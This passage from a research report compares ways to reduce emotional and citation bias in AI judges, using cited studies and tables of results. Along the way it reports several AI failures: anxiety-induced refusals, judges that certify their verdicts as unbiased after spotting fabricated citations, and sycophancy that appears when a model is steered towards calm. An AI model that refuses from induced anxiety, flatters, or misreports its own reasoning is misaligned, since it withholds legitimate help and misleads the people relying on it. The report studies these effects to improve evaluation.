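Naming the source shrinks the bias by three marks, which removes most of it. Telling the model to ignore the piece overcorrects, so Tom gains two marks from Ruth's bereavement. Asking for reasons makes the model stricter with everyone but doesn't change the bias. Without the neutral column, a researcher would see only that Tom's mark fell from 70 to 67, and might conclude that asking for reasons had made the bias worse.

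The line that names the source avoids words like "death" and "grief", which would add emotional content close to the essay. A smaller shift might still mean only that the line made clear which text belonged to which task. A version that says "Ruth's piece and Tom's essay are separate items" would test that explanation.

The test only works if there is a shift to reduce, so it makes sense to start with one that researchers have already measured against a neutral control, such as the shift that Shaw and colleagues' unpleasant stories caused in Qwen3-4B.

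If each shift varies independently across essays with a standard deviation of 3 marks, detecting a one-mark difference between two shifts would take about 140 essays.

### Why a warning can backfire

A warning about emotional content has to mention that content, which may increase its influence. In Claude, referring back to a person reactivated the emotion connected with that person, so "ignore Ruth's grief" might cause the grief to affect the marking of an essay that would otherwise not have recalled it. Claude's late layers distinguish "feeling" an emotion from "not feeling" it, which suggests that a capable model could handle such an instruction. No experiment has settled which effect is stronger. The instruction "Mark only the text under the heading Essay" avoids the problem because it does not mention the grief.

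A warning can also make a model more wary in general, as the plain instruction in *EmoRSS* may have done with Qwen.

The best evidence of overcorrection concerns citations. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave model judges pairs of answers in which one had citations or other signs of a source. Judges tended to favour that answer even when the content was the same. At the start, worse answers with citations won as much as 50.5% of the time with one judge. Increasingly strict instructions to ignore the citations eliminated these wins.

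The instructions also made judges miss real differences. In 100 of the pairs, both answers were correct, but the cited answer omitted or weakened a step in the evidence. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. Under an instruction to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and called nearly all the rest ties. Under the strictest instruction, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time, but that instruction told judges to declare ties, so the 71.5% better indicates the problem. All the judges still recognised clearly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a test that used only obvious errors would not have revealed this problem.

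A judge warned to disregard feelings might also disregard remorse, fear or provocation when these are evidence. Any test of such a warning should therefore include cases where the emotion ought to change the verdict.

Warnings sometimes help. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on 500 science questions where the emotional tone of the answers could mislead them. They compared a warning given beforehand with a self-critique, in which the judge checked its first verdict for bias and then decided again.

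| Judge | Standard instructions | With a warning | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% |

The figures are the share of correct choices. Self-critique helped all three judges by 3 to 4 points, while the warning helped Claude most and gpt-oss not at all. For Claude, a critique that asked about "any systematic bias" worked as well as one that named the bias. The judges may therefore have benefited partly from looking again, and asking them only to recheck their choices would show how much. The emotion was part of the answers they were judging, so the results may not apply to Ruth's account.

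Self-critique corrected only 28 of the 106 mistakes Claude made when wrong answers cited invented authorities, while warning Claude beforehand corrected 62. In its critiques, Claude often recognised that the citation was fabricated but still called the verdict unbiased.

### Remedies compared

Judging each item in a separate context is the most reliable remedy because it works whichever explanation of the mechanism is right. It also requires less processing than one long conversation, since the inputs are shorter. It does not help when the emotional text and the item are in the same message.

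In that case, a first model can rewrite the item without the irrelevant material and a second can judge the result. Zhao, Wang and Chen tried this with citations. The three commercial judges then chose the more complete answer 97% to 100% of the time, at 5.3 to 5.9 times the price of a single judgment. The rewriting step may explain part of this success, because it recorded missing evidence and so did some of the judging. With emotional material, the rewriting model would still read the sad text, and it might remove feelings that matter.

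Asking a model to reason first does not always prevent the bias. It removed most of the effect of the remark about the colour purple, but prompted fear influenced the verdict through the reasoning.

Averaging over contexts reduces the variation in a judge's marks but not their average bias. Suppose a judge marks each essay after K different earlier conversations, whose effects have a mean of δ and a standard deviation of σ. The average mark still has a bias of δ, but its standard deviation from context to context falls to σ/√K. One unusual conversation is therefore less likely to distort an essay's mark, but if every conversation is sad, their shared effect remains. Averaging also takes K runs per essay, while marking with an empty context takes one.

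In one study, calming text reversed much of the effect of traumatic text, but the study measured a model's anxiety scores rather than its judgments. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. Its average score was 30.8 with no added text and 67.8 after first-person accounts of traumatic events, such as a road accident or a military ambush. When a relaxation exercise of about 300 words followed the account, the average was 44.4, about 63% of the way back to the original score. Neutral text reduced the score less.

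The model reread the account, and any relaxation exercise, before each of the 20 questions, so the scores don't measure how long an effect lasts. Ben-Zion and colleagues tested only one model, which is now obsolete. A relaxation exercise is also irrelevant emotional text. Since steering Claude towards calm made it more sycophantic, a soothing passage could replace a harsh bias with a lenient one.

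Correcting activations requires access to the model's internals. In *EmoRSS*, a correction strong enough to reduce refusals substantially also removed some refusals that anxiety had not caused. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion vectors to monitor the model instead, with strong activation triggering a human review. Monitoring cannot distort the verdict, but it may miss influences that the vectors do not capture.

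It is also possible to correct the answer afterwards. Wang and colleagues estimated the straight line relating a model's margins with and without an irrelevant passage, then reversed it:

corrected margin = (m₁ − b) / a

On new questions from the same four benchmarks, the method cut the share of changed answers from 17–36% to 6–15%. A line estimated on one benchmark also worked on the other three. The passages were unemotional, and the method needs access to the model's probabilities.

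| Remedy | Strongest evidence | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate context | Removes the cause | Cheap, but no help within a single message |
| Rewriting before judging | Restored nearly all correct choices in the citation test | 5 to 6 times the price, and may remove relevant emotion |
| Warning | Helped two of three judges with emotional answers | Almost free, but can overcorrect |
| Self-critique | Helped all three judges by 3 to 4 points | Extra steps for every verdict |
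| Reasoning first | Removed most of one irrelevant effect | Longer replies, and can carry an emotion forward |
| Averaging over contexts | No direct test with emotional text | Several times the price, and leaves any shared bias |
| Calming text | Lowered questionnaire scores only | About 300 extra words, and may add a new bias |
| Activation correction | Reduced refusals in two small models | Needs internal access, and changes other behaviour |
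| Correcting the answer | More than halved changed answers after unemotional text | Needs probabilities and a set of test questions |

Agents are harder to protect because they often have to read emotional material to do their work. An agent that pays bills may have to read angry emails while looking for invoices in the same inbox. But it can pass each invoice to a fresh copy of the model with fixed instructions, and let that copy decide whether to pay. The agent should pass on the original invoice, since a summary written after reading an angry email could reflect that anger.
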